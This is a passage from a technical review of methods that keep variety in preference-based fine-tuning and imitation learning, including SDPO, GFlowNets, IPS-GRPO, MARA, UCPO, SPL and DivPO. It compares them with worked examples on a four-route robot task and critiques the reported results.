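Stochastic dominance could have been tested against stronger baselines. Neither of the two baselines used is described as having a KL penalty, although in the four-route example a KL penalty with β = 0.1 was enough to satisfy both rankers when the reward was their mean score. Max-min training, which raises the reward of whoever is worst off, would also have been a natural baseline for a problem with two known rankers.

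Another candidate is the method of Javed and colleagues, which considers several possible reward functions at once. They tested it on a related task in which the robot picks up rubbish while avoiding grey border regions. With only three comparisons between demonstrations, the robot collected an average of 8.4 pieces per trial, against 2.6 when training used the single reward function that best fitted the comparisons. Treating Point Bot's two rankers as two possible reward functions would have allowed a direct comparison with SDPO. Their method might have produced a partial detour instead of two styles, which would have shown more clearly how hedging differs from preserving variety.

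The paper is a three-page extended abstract that tests SDPO in one environment with two simulated rankers, so it doesn't show how well SDPO works when real people choose carelessly. It also doesn't test SDPO on language models. Melnyk and colleagues did test a dominance method on language models, but they didn't check whether each ranker benefits.

### Whether one ranker's gain can make up for another's loss

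Self-play has the highest average welfare, 1.772 compared with 1.090 for SDPO. Whether that makes it the better method depends on whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

A utilitarian, who judges a policy by the sum of everyone's gains and losses, would choose self-play because ranker 1's gain is about eight times ranker 2's loss. The two groups don't have to be equally large for this to hold. If each ranker's change is measured in that ranker's own standard deviations, self-play has a higher weighted average than SDPO whenever ranker 1 represents more than 36% of users.

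Refusing every trade of this kind can mean giving up large benefits. Suppose a developer updates a robot many times, and each update helps most users a lot and harms a few slightly. If different people are harmed each time, accepting all the updates could leave everyone better off than blocking them all.

This argument is weaker when the same people keep losing, as ranker 2 does under both baselines, because no part of ranker 1's gain can be passed on to make up for ranker 2's loss. If users could vote on whether to install the new policy, ranker 2 would have good reason to refuse either baseline, while both rankers could accept SDPO.

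Adding up rewards also requires a common scale. A change of one standard deviation in their own reward may matter more to ranker 2 than to ranker 1. If ranker 2 wants to avoid grey regions because the robot might get stuck in mud, one bad crossing could outweigh many slightly shorter trips. The researchers could calculate average welfare only because they knew the true reward functions.

The requirement that nobody be worse off has its own weakness, in that it depends on the starting policy. On Point Bot, the mix of demonstrations largely determines how often the cloned policy avoids the grey regions, and therefore how much the requirement guarantees ranker 2.

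A less strict rule would maximise total reward provided nobody's average reward falls. This rule would permit much higher welfare than SDPO achieved, according to the published figures. If the robot used the self-play policy on a random 60% of trips and the SDPO policy on the rest, ranker 1 would gain 1.33 standard deviations and ranker 2 0.04. Average welfare would rise by 1.50.

This mixture would still fail the dominance test for ranker 2, because the pairing score couldn't exceed about 81%. Ranker 2 would therefore be worse off under some scores consistent with its ordering. The mixture looks like a better choice than SDPO alone for a developer who trusts the reward functions. A developer who has only rankings couldn't tell whether the mixture had harmed ranker 2, so the stricter test is easier to defend in that case.

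### Keeping several styles in imitation learning

SDPO can't recover a way of driving that the starting policy has lost, so the imitation stage matters too. Members of the same research group had worked on that stage earlier. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues assumed that human demonstrations vary in quality and looked for behaviour unambiguously better than all of them. Where that is impossible, their method minimises the shortfall. High-quality demonstrations influence the result most, because poor ones are easy to beat.

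This makes sense when some demonstrators are more skilled than others, but less so when they want different things. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that everyone is trying to do the best possible job by the same standard. It assumes instead that people often choose behaviour that is good enough by their own standards, which can change over time.

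Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* that matching or exceeding demonstrators' average performance doesn't teach a policy to support qualitatively different demonstrations. They instead propose stochastic dominance over the demonstrations' rewards, across a range of reward functions.

An example shows why this is more demanding. Suppose half the demonstrations follow a 10-metre path with 4 metres in grey regions, and the other half follow a 14-metre path that avoids them. The average demonstration is 12 metres long with 2 metres of grey. A robot that always takes a 12-metre path with 2 metres of grey never drives in either demonstrated style, but it matches the demonstrators' average reward under any reward function that subtracts a fixed amount per metre of length and per metre of grey.

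Dominance rules this imitation out. Half the demonstrations are 10 metres long and half avoid the grey regions completely, but the robot never achieves either. To dominate the demonstrations under both a reward function that considers only length and one that considers only the grey regions, at least half the robot's trips must be no longer than 10 metres and at least half must be free of grey. If no path meets both conditions, the robot has to split its trips evenly between the two styles.

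To turn this into a training method, Farajzadeh and colleagues use optimal transport to pair the imitator's trips with demonstrations, and define the training objective over those pairs. With a single reward function, sorting both sets by reward would be enough to pair them. With several, the sorted orders can conflict, since the shorter path ranks first by length and last by grey, so the method matches the trips themselves. If every trip is at least as good as its partner under every reward function in the range, the imitator dominates the demonstrations under all of them.

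If the imitator in the example always took the shorter path, half its trips would have to be matched with demonstrations of the detour. Anyone who dislikes the grey regions would consider those trips worse than the demonstrations, so training would favour bringing the detour back. The matching can also use the imitator's support, the set of trips it can produce, instead of a sample of its trips.

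In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu also minimise violations of stochastic dominance when learning from demonstrations. They do this to infer a distribution over rewards and account for risk, so their method deals more with uncertainty about what a demonstrator wants than with differences between demonstrators.

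## Training towards a distribution with several peaks

SDPO derives its target distribution from rankings. Developers who have numerical scores can instead choose a target directly, for example by giving every good output the same probability, and then train the policy to match it. If the target has several peaks and training succeeds, the policy will have them too.

Ordinary fine-tuning already has a target distribution, though developers rarely choose it deliberately. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that with a KL penalty, the target is π\*, the exponentially weighted optimum given earlier, which often has a single peak when β is small. Other targets give each output a probability proportional to its reward, give all good outputs the same probability, or match each output's probability to the share of people who would choose it.

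### Early work on text generation

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced generative distributional control in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). The method lets a developer set conditions for the policy's output as a whole, for example that every text is a biography and that half the biographies are about women. A reward for single texts can't express the second condition, because a biography of a woman is neither right nor wrong on its own. Among the distributions that meet the conditions, the method targets the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

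Nobody can sample from this target directly, but developers can calculate a number *P*(*y*) proportional to the target probability of any text *y*. The algorithm therefore samples texts from the current policy and weights each one by *P*(*y*)/π(*y*), where π(*y*) is the policy's probability of producing that text. Texts that the policy produces too rarely therefore count for more. In 2023, Go, Korbak and colleagues generalised this method as f-DPG, which lets developers choose among several measures of the gap between policy and target.

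### Probability in proportion to reward

If rewards are never negative, a simple target with several peaks is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\sum_{y'} r(y')}.$$

In the four-route example, the mean scores are 0.92 for D, 0.88 for A, 0.22 for d and 0.18 for a, which add up to 2.2. Dividing each score by that total gives a target of 42% D, 40% A, 10% d and 8% a. This target keeps both good routes, but 18% of trips still take a clumsy one.

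Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build an object step by step and are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. They treat reward as a flow through a network. The flow out of each partly built object equals the flow into it, and the flow into a finished object equals its reward. If the robot first chooses between direct and detour and then between clean and clumsy, the direct branch carries 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.14 of the total flow of 2.2, so the robot takes it 52% of the time. On that branch it drives cleanly 81% of the time, which gives the required 42% for D.

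FlowRL applies this idea to language models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL learns the constant that normalises a target proportional to the exponential of the reward. Its target is therefore closer to π\* than to one strictly proportional to the reward.

Sinha and colleagues propose a simpler correction, inverse probability scaling. They divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes no longer gain an advantage from being common. The objective is

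$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\left[\frac{r(o)}{p(o)}\right],$$

where training treats the *p*(*o*) in the denominator as a fixed number. Otherwise the probabilities would cancel, leaving a constant and nothing to learn. For a softmax policy with logits *z*ᵢ, the gradient gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \sum_o p_o\,\frac{r_o}{p_o}\,\big(\mathbf{1}[o=i]-p_i\big) = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

Training stops changing the policy when the right-hand side is zero for every outcome, which happens when *p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ/Σ*r*ₖ. With all four routes at 25%, D's logit rises at a rate of 0.92 − 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.37 and A's at 0.33, while d's falls at 0.33 and a's at 0.37. D's logit stops rising when D's probability reaches 42%.

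Sinha and colleagues show that the proportional distribution is a stopping point. The same update is also the gradient of Σ*r*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which has its only maximum at that distribution. This gives a stronger result, that exact training leads to the proportional distribution from any starting point if all rewards are positive. The update also uses the same weighting as generative distributional control, with the reward in place of *P*.

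The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. Suppose a group contains six copies of answer B and two of answer C, all correct. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. Scaling changes the rewards to 1.33 for B and 4 for C, so the update moves probability towards C.

Sinha and colleagues first tested this on a grid with four equally good peaks. GRPO and FlowRL each collapsed onto one peak, and both had an average error of 0.028 relative to the proportional target, compared with 0.0030 for IPS-GRPO. These figures are apparently averages over the grid's cells, since a policy stuck on one of four equal peaks would have a total distance of at least 1.5. In a four-dimensional version with 16 peaks, IPS-GRPO's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.00037 compared with 0.00052.

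They then trained a language model on the three kinds of puzzle described earlier and measured the share of valid solutions it found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logic programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| IPS-GRPO | 44% | 90% | 61% |

These gains are large but depend on the group size. On the causal puzzles, groups of four gave only 18%, and larger groups gave between 26% and 44% without a clear pattern. The method also needs a way to recognise when two outputs are the same outcome. If a group contains eight differently worded stories, each has a frequency of one in eight. Scaling then multiplies all the rewards by the same number, which GRPO's normalisation cancels out.

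Sinha and colleagues also report gains in designing drug molecules, but one of their baselines looks far too weak. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, the established method REINVENT found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues used REINVENT to find 100 molecules above the same threshold in about 1,430 evaluations.

### When mediocre outputs outnumber good ones

A proportional target depends on how many outputs there are at each level of quality. Suppose a model can give 10 excellent answers with a reward of 1 each and 1,000 mediocre ones with a reward of 0.1 each. The mediocre answers have a combined reward of 100 and the excellent ones 10, so the model gives a mediocre answer about 91% of the time. This problem is severe in language because there are usually far more ways to write a poor answer than a good one.

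Raising the rewards to a power reduces the share of poor outputs in the target. With the fifth power, the four-route target becomes 56% D and 44% A, with less than 0.1% for the clumsy routes. But the exponent also magnifies small differences between good outputs, so with the hundredth power D gets 99%.

The problem disappears when wrong answers have a reward of exactly zero and all correct answers have the same reward, because the proportional target is then uniform over the correct answers. HypoSpace, the benchmark used for the puzzle results, scores solutions as valid or invalid, so it doesn't test how IPS-GRPO performs when there are many mediocre outputs.

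### Equal probability for every good output

Another way to exclude mediocre outputs is to set a threshold and aim for equal probabilities above it. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, does this by changing the rewards within ordinary KL-penalised training. It picks an anchor *z*, the output that the reference policy finds most likely among those that reach a threshold τ. The new reward is

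$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau,\\[2pt] r(z) + \beta\log\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

Every good output therefore gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus for being rarer than the anchor. Putting this reward into the formula for π\* cancels the output's own reference probability and leaves π_ref(*z*) exp(*r*(*z*)/β), which is the same for every good output. For example, if a model initially gives one correct answer a probability of 20% and another 2%, the rarer one gets a bonus of β log 10 (0.23 at β = 0.1), which makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

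With a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.1, the four-route target gives D and A just under 50% each and the clumsy routes about 0.1%. D and A are equally likely at any β, and lowering β only makes the clumsy routes less likely. At β = 1, about a third of trips would still take a clumsy route.

GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter language model for answering either 1 or 2. With ordinary rewards, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, while many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often. They also trained a smaller model on chat requests, using a reward model, and tested it on creative questions.

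| Model | Reward on test questions | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

RLOO is another policy-gradient method. The two versions of MARA differ in the direction of the KL penalty. MARA achieved a higher test reward and produced more distinct answers than both baselines. But the counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, and semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, stayed below its starting level for every trained model.

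Lochab and colleagues propose the same kind of target for tasks where a program checks the answers. Their method, uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), maximises

$$\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where *Z* is the total probability of a correct answer, *q* is the policy's distribution among correct answers, *u* is the uniform distribution over them, and τ is the weight of the penalty. The only optimum is to give no wrong answers and all correct ones equally often. In practice, UCPO shifts credit from likely correct samples to unlikely ones. If two correct samples have relative probabilities of 90% and 10%, GRPO gives each half the credit. With τ at 0.5, UCPO gives 30% to the likelier one and 70% to the other.

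A worst-case theorem supports the uniform target. Suppose up to *s* of the *m* correct answers stop working after training, but nobody knows which. In the worst case, these are the *s* answers that the policy gives most often. They have at least *s*/*m* of the probability, and exactly that much only if all the answers are equally likely. The uniform policy therefore keeps the most probability on working answers in the worst case. With four correct answers, it still works 75% of the time after losing one, while a policy that gives one answer 70% of the time could drop to 30%. If developers know that some answers are less likely to fail than others, an uneven policy may do better on average.

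Lochab and colleagues also state that the uniform policy is exactly optimal under a small enough entropy bonus, but this is true only in the limit as the bonus approaches zero. With any positive bonus, each wrong answer keeps some probability, which matters if there are very many wrong answers.

They compared UCPO with GRPO and five other methods on five sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average scores, including those of the method that came closest to UCPO on pass@64.

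| Model | GRPO, pass@1 / pass@64 | Closest alternative | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% / 74.8% | 35.1% / 77.9% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% / 79.7% | 46.4% / 83.1% | 47.6% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% / 68.4% | 32.1% / 72.4% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

UCPO clearly beats GRPO with 64 attempts, but its lead over the closest alternative is less than one point. The alternatives lose more accuracy on the first attempt (pass@1), so UCPO's main advantage is a better balance between first-attempt accuracy and accuracy over 64 attempts. On the smallest model, it still lowers pass@1 by two points. The largest gain over GRPO on any one test set, from 43% to 57% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, is four more problems out of 30. Correct solutions also shared fewer equations, with the average diversity score rising from 0.182 to 0.215.

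### What a uniform target takes on trust

The threshold determines which modes the policy keeps. In the four-route example, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 excludes A, and the policy always takes D. Lowering it to 0.15 gives all four routes equal probability. In their chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold to an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so "good" meant better than most of the current samples.

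A uniform target also relies on the reward being right about every output above the threshold. If 10 good answers and 90 flawed ones all pass the check, 90% of the policy's answers will be flawed. If the reward is an average over people, a threshold can also exclude a minority's favourite. A route that ranker 1 scores at 0.1 and ranker 2 at 1 has a mean of 0.46, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

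Giving every acceptable text equal probability does not give every strategy equal probability. If one proof strategy has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, a uniform distribution over those texts puts 99% of the probability on the first strategy. In their theory, Lochab and colleagues treat each correct answer as a group of solutions that share a strategy, but the UCPO update uses the probabilities of individual texts. An unusual wording of a common strategy can therefore get extra credit for rarity.

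### Probability equal to people's choice shares

If the aim is to represent a population, the target can be the share of people who would choose each output. Xiao and colleagues worked out what to add to the reward to make this the optimum. They start with an unknown term *R* that depends only on an output's probability, and maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big).$$

At the optimum, *r*ᵢ + *R*(πᵢ) + πᵢ*R*′(πᵢ) must be the same for every output. Under the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to several options, choice shares are proportional to exp(*r*ᵢ), so matching them requires *r*ᵢ to equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

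$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log\pi + \text{constant}, \qquad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with *C*₁ and *C*₂ add the same amount to the objective whatever the policy, so only −log π matters. Its average is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is. Matching choice shares therefore requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues want this only for questions of opinion or taste, which have no single correct answer.

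The plain version worked badly on a small language model, OPT-1.3B. The model's perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. For the larger Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.2 with the plain version and 5.5 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless texts may be to blame, because they vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the reward model may not score them reliably. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. If 10³⁰ of them made sense, they would have to score about 147 points higher than the rest to get half the probability.

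Their solution is to apply the entropy bonus only to meaningful responses and heavily penalise the others. This reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's choice shares from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The test measures agreement with the reward model, which may misrepresent people's choices.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, keeps the reference policy but controls its influence separately. The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a penalty for outputs that the reference policy finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives these parts different weights, α for entropy and β for closeness to the reference. The optimum for a vote share *p* is

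$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p(y)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. Setting α to 1 stops training from amplifying the majority, and a small β keeps the reference policy's influence low. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer apples but the reference policy picks oranges 80% of the time. A policy trained with SPL at α = 1 and β = 0.1 picks apples 67% of the time, compared with 37% when both weights are 1. Xiao and colleagues' target gives 70%.

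For the four routes, these methods should use scores fitted to people's votes. The mean scores are too close together, so applying Xiao and colleagues' formula to them would leave a third of trips clumsy. The table compares the targets.

| Target | D | A | d and a together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to mean score | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Uniform above 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal to vote shares | 60% | 40% | 0% |
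| SPL, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, on votes | 88% | 12% | 0% |

All but the last stochastically dominate the starting policy for both rankers. SPL with these weights leaves ranker 2 with fewer detours than before.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the HH-RLHF preference data and compared SPL with DPO. The usual way to get more variety from a DPO model is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. This affects every token separately, so errors build up, and at a temperature of 1.4 some of the model's stories turned into nonsense. SPL instead flattens the distribution over whole texts. It balanced quality and variety better than DPO in all nine combinations of three quality and three variety measures. When DPO used more careful sampling methods, SPL still did best in six of the nine.

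In mathematics, SPL helped only on hard problems, while standard DPO did best on easy and medium ones. On the hardest school problems, SPL's success rate with 128 attempts was 10% higher than standard DPO's and 4% higher than DPO's at a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's success rate with 128. Slocum and colleagues found that values of α between β and 1 worked best, perhaps because giving the majority some extra weight filters out careless votes.

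### Whether the direction of the KL divergence matters

The KL divergence between a policy and a target depends on which one supplies the samples. Reverse KL, KL(π‖*p*), averages over the policy's outputs, and forward KL, KL(*p*‖π), averages over the target's. Suppose there are four routes, and the target puts half its probability on D and half on A. A policy that always takes D has a reverse KL of only 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it never takes A. A policy that takes all four routes equally often has a forward KL of 0.69, but its reverse KL is infinite because it takes routes the target excludes. Researchers therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering.

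*Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) both attribute lost variety to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the target matters more. Forward and reverse KL are each zero only when the policy equals the target, so a flexible model that trains for long enough reaches the same result with either. The choice between them matters for a limited model, such as the earlier robot controller with a single central path. Reverse KL would favour one side of an obstacle, while forward KL would favour a wide spread that includes the obstacle.

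GX-Chen and colleagues also distinguish between matching a target with forward KL and adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward. Matching amounts to supervised learning on samples from the target, as in the last step of SDPO. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, and its optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two correct answers with equal rewards still keep their original ratio, so a rare one stays rare. For the four routes with mean scores, the two penalties compare as follows.

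| β | Reverse KL: D / A / clumsy | Forward KL: D / A / clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.8% / 40.1% / 0.1% | 62.2% / 31.2% / 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% / 1.8% / almost 0 | 93.5% / 5.9% / 0.7% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% / almost 0 / almost 0 | 99.3% / 0.6% / 0.1% |

At β = 0.1, the forward penalty keeps fewer detours and far more clumsy trips, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues. At smaller values of β, it preserves more detours, because A's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But neither penalty prevents the policy from concentrating on D.

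*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO). For each group of sampled answers, DMPO builds a target distribution proportional to the exponential of their rewards and adds a term to GRPO that pulls the policy's relative preferences towards it. The paper's argument against reverse KL is that GRPO corresponds to a target with all its probability on the best answer. But matching that target with forward KL would also give a single answer, so this is an argument against the target rather than against reverse KL.

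DMPO also minimises the squared difference between the two distributions in training instead of forward KL, for numerical stability. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy. If an answer of 100 tokens and one of 200 both average −0.5 per token, DMPO treats them as equally likely, although the policy is e⁵⁰ times as likely to produce the shorter one.

The experiments used optimisation problems such as finding a short route through several cities. Valid solutions were scored against one from a specialised solver, and invalid solutions scored zero. On text problems, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. On visual problems, DMPO scored 43.1%, FlowRL 38.9% and GRPO 38.4%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the visual problems, so the gain came from combining it with GRPO. In mathematics, average accuracy was 44.5% for DMPO, 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for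 FlowRL. These scores measure quality, not the number of different solutions found. DMPO's policy even had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the paper interprets as more structured variety.

*The Choice of Divergence* has stronger evidence, but its method, DPH-RL, changes more than the direction of the KL divergence. Before training, the starting model attempts each problem eight times. On problems it usually solves, the forward-KL version of DPH-RL trains the model to reproduce the starting model's stored correct answers. On the others, it maximises reward with no penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to forward-KL penalties doesn't apply to this version, because it uses forward KL to match those correct answers.

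The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries in SQL. The Bird test set resembles the training data, while Spider and the mathematics problems test whether the model kept its other abilities. The mathematics column gives the average score over six test sets, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
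| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, the two directions performed almost equally well. The forward version's advantage was on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that its main benefit is preventing the model from forgetting what it could already do. In the main experiments, the forward version stored only one answer for each mastered problem, which can preserve the ability to solve that problem but can't show the model several ways of solving it. The reverse-KL baseline learned from the current policy's own samples and had no stored answers to rehearse, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of direction. In tests of intermediate divergences, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 83.6% as the divergence moved towards forward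 KL, which somewhat supports the paper's explanation.

GX-Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of the penalty still has some effect. In the task with answers 1 and 2, changing the target with MARA increased variety under both penalties, but on creative questions MARA had higher average scores with the forward penalty than with the reverse one. FlowRL's collapse on the grid is also hard to attribute to its target, which gives equal probability to peaks with equal rewards, so the way a method approaches its target must matter too.

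In 2023, Go and colleagues used f-DPG to isolate the effect of the divergence by changing it while keeping the target fixed. The choice of divergence affected both quality and variety. None was best on every task, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's distribution and the target with their average, often balanced quality and variety better than forward KL.

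## Rewarding sets of outputs for being good and different

Matching a target distribution requires a developer to decide how probable each output should be. The developer can instead sample several outputs for the same prompt and give extra reward to good ones that differ from the rest, which requires only a measure of quality and a way to tell outputs apart.

### Quality-diversity search

Researchers in evolutionary computing had a similar aim when they developed quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. A well-known example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It sorts solutions into cells by features the user chooses, such as which side of an obstacle a robot passes on. The algorithm repeatedly makes a random change to a stored solution and finds the cell where the new version belongs. It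 keeps the new version if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

In the four-route example, direct routes could form one cell and detours another. The clean direct route D would replace the clumsy direct route d, and the clean detour A would replace the clumsy detour a. The algorithm never compares A with D, so it keeps A even though A scores slightly lower. But MAP-Elites stores its solutions in an archive, while fine-tuning has to build the variety into a single policy.

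### How DivPO chooses its training pairs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, add variety to DPO by changing which pairs of answers the model learns from. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of answers to a prompt from the model.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Take the range from the lowest score to the highest. Answers within ρ percent of that range from the top form the chosen set, and answers within the same distance of the bottom form the rejected set.
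4. Pair the rarest answer in the chosen set with the commonest one in the rejected set.
5. Train on these pairs with the usual DPO loss.

At ρ = 0, this is the common form of DPO that pairs the best answer with the worst. At ρ = 50%, every answer belongs to one of the two sets. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways of measuring rarity: the probability the model assigns to the answer, how often the answer's words appear in the pool, and a rating from another language model.

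Suppose the robot makes eight trips, and the reward model gives each one the mean of the two rankers' scores.

| Route | Trips in the pool | Score | Set at ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, clean direct route | 4 | 0.92 | Chosen |
| A, clean detour | 1 | 0.88 | Chosen |
| d, clumsy direct route | 2 | 0.22 | Rejected |
| a, clumsy detour | 1 | 0.18 | Rejected |

The scores span 0.74, so the chosen set covers the top 0.074 of that range and the rejected set covers the bottom 0.074. Ordinary DPO would train the robot to prefer D to a, while DivPO trains it to prefer A to d. At ρ = 5%, the chosen set would only go down to 0.883, which excludes A, and DivPO would pick the same pair as DPO.

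The threshold depends on the pool, which becomes a problem once the pool no longer contains clumsy trips. If a later pool contains seven trips by D and one by A, the scores span only 0.04. D then falls in the chosen set and A in the rejected set at any ρ up to 50%, so DivPO trains the robot to avoid the detour. This could happen in online training, which draws new pools from the current model, but a fixed threshold of 0.8 would prevent it.

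### What DivPO achieved

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. Before this training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. All correctly formatted answers had the same reward, so the researchers trained the model to prefer rare answers to common ones, and added other preference pairs to teach the format.

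They then generated 10,000 answers and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers. The average was 54.1% for online DivPO and 8.5% for online DPO. DivPO's figure is more than six times as high, a difference of 45.6 percentage points, which the abstract misdescribes as 45.6% more diverse. The untrained model's 24.1% overstates its diversity, because only 46% of its answers were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

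In a second task, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more unique words than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model write 16 stories per title from these lists.

| Source of the word lists | Quality of the stories | Unique words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1609 | 766 |
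| DPO | 0.1638 | 708 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 0.1625 | 737 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 0.1600 | 814 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 0.1528 | 921 |

Raising ρ bought variety at the cost of quality. The measures count words, so they don't show whether the stories had different plots.

### Dividing credit among three samples

DivPO learns from two answers in each pool. Online methods can instead adjust the reward of every answer in a group.

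Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING) in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. DARLING uses a classifier trained on human judgements to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, measure how much the group's variety would change without a particular answer. If *m*(*y*) is the average similarity between answer *y* and the others in set *S*, the set's diversity and the answer's contribution are

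$$D(S) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\log\big(1+m(y)\big), \qquad s_i = D(S) - D(S\setminus\{y_i\}).$$

SetPO adds λ*s*ᵢ to the answer's usual advantage, where λ sets the importance of variety.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) scores a set of outputs by multiplying its average reward by the share of its outputs that are distinct. If all the outputs are the same, the score is zero. Every output in the set gets the same learning signal, which is the set's score minus the average score of sets sampled from the same starting point.

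Suppose a group contains an answer B, a near copy of B, and a different answer C. We treat the similarity between B and its near copy as 1, and their similarity to C as 0. The first two columns of numbers apply when all three answers are correct, and the last shows what C would receive if it were wrong.

| Method | Each copy of B | C | C if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| DARLING | −0.17 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
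| SetPO with GRPO | −0.27λ | +0.42λ | −1.41 + 0.42λ |
| Polychromic score of the set | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

DARLING and SetPO both move probability from the copies to C when all three answers are correct. If C is wrong, DARLING gives it no reward, however original it is. SetPO reduces the penalty for C, and a λ above about 3.3 would turn that penalty into a bonus. When every answer in a group is wrong, the ordinary advantages are all zero, so SetPO can also favour the most unusual wrong answer.

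A wrong C receives the same polychromic credit as the correct copies of B because Hamid and colleagues want training to encourage unusual attempts that may lead to success later. But the objective can also reward failures that never lead to success. Suppose a task has two successful routes, the policy uses them equally often, and every failed attempt counts as a new kind. With sets of four, the expected score is highest when about 18% of attempts fail.

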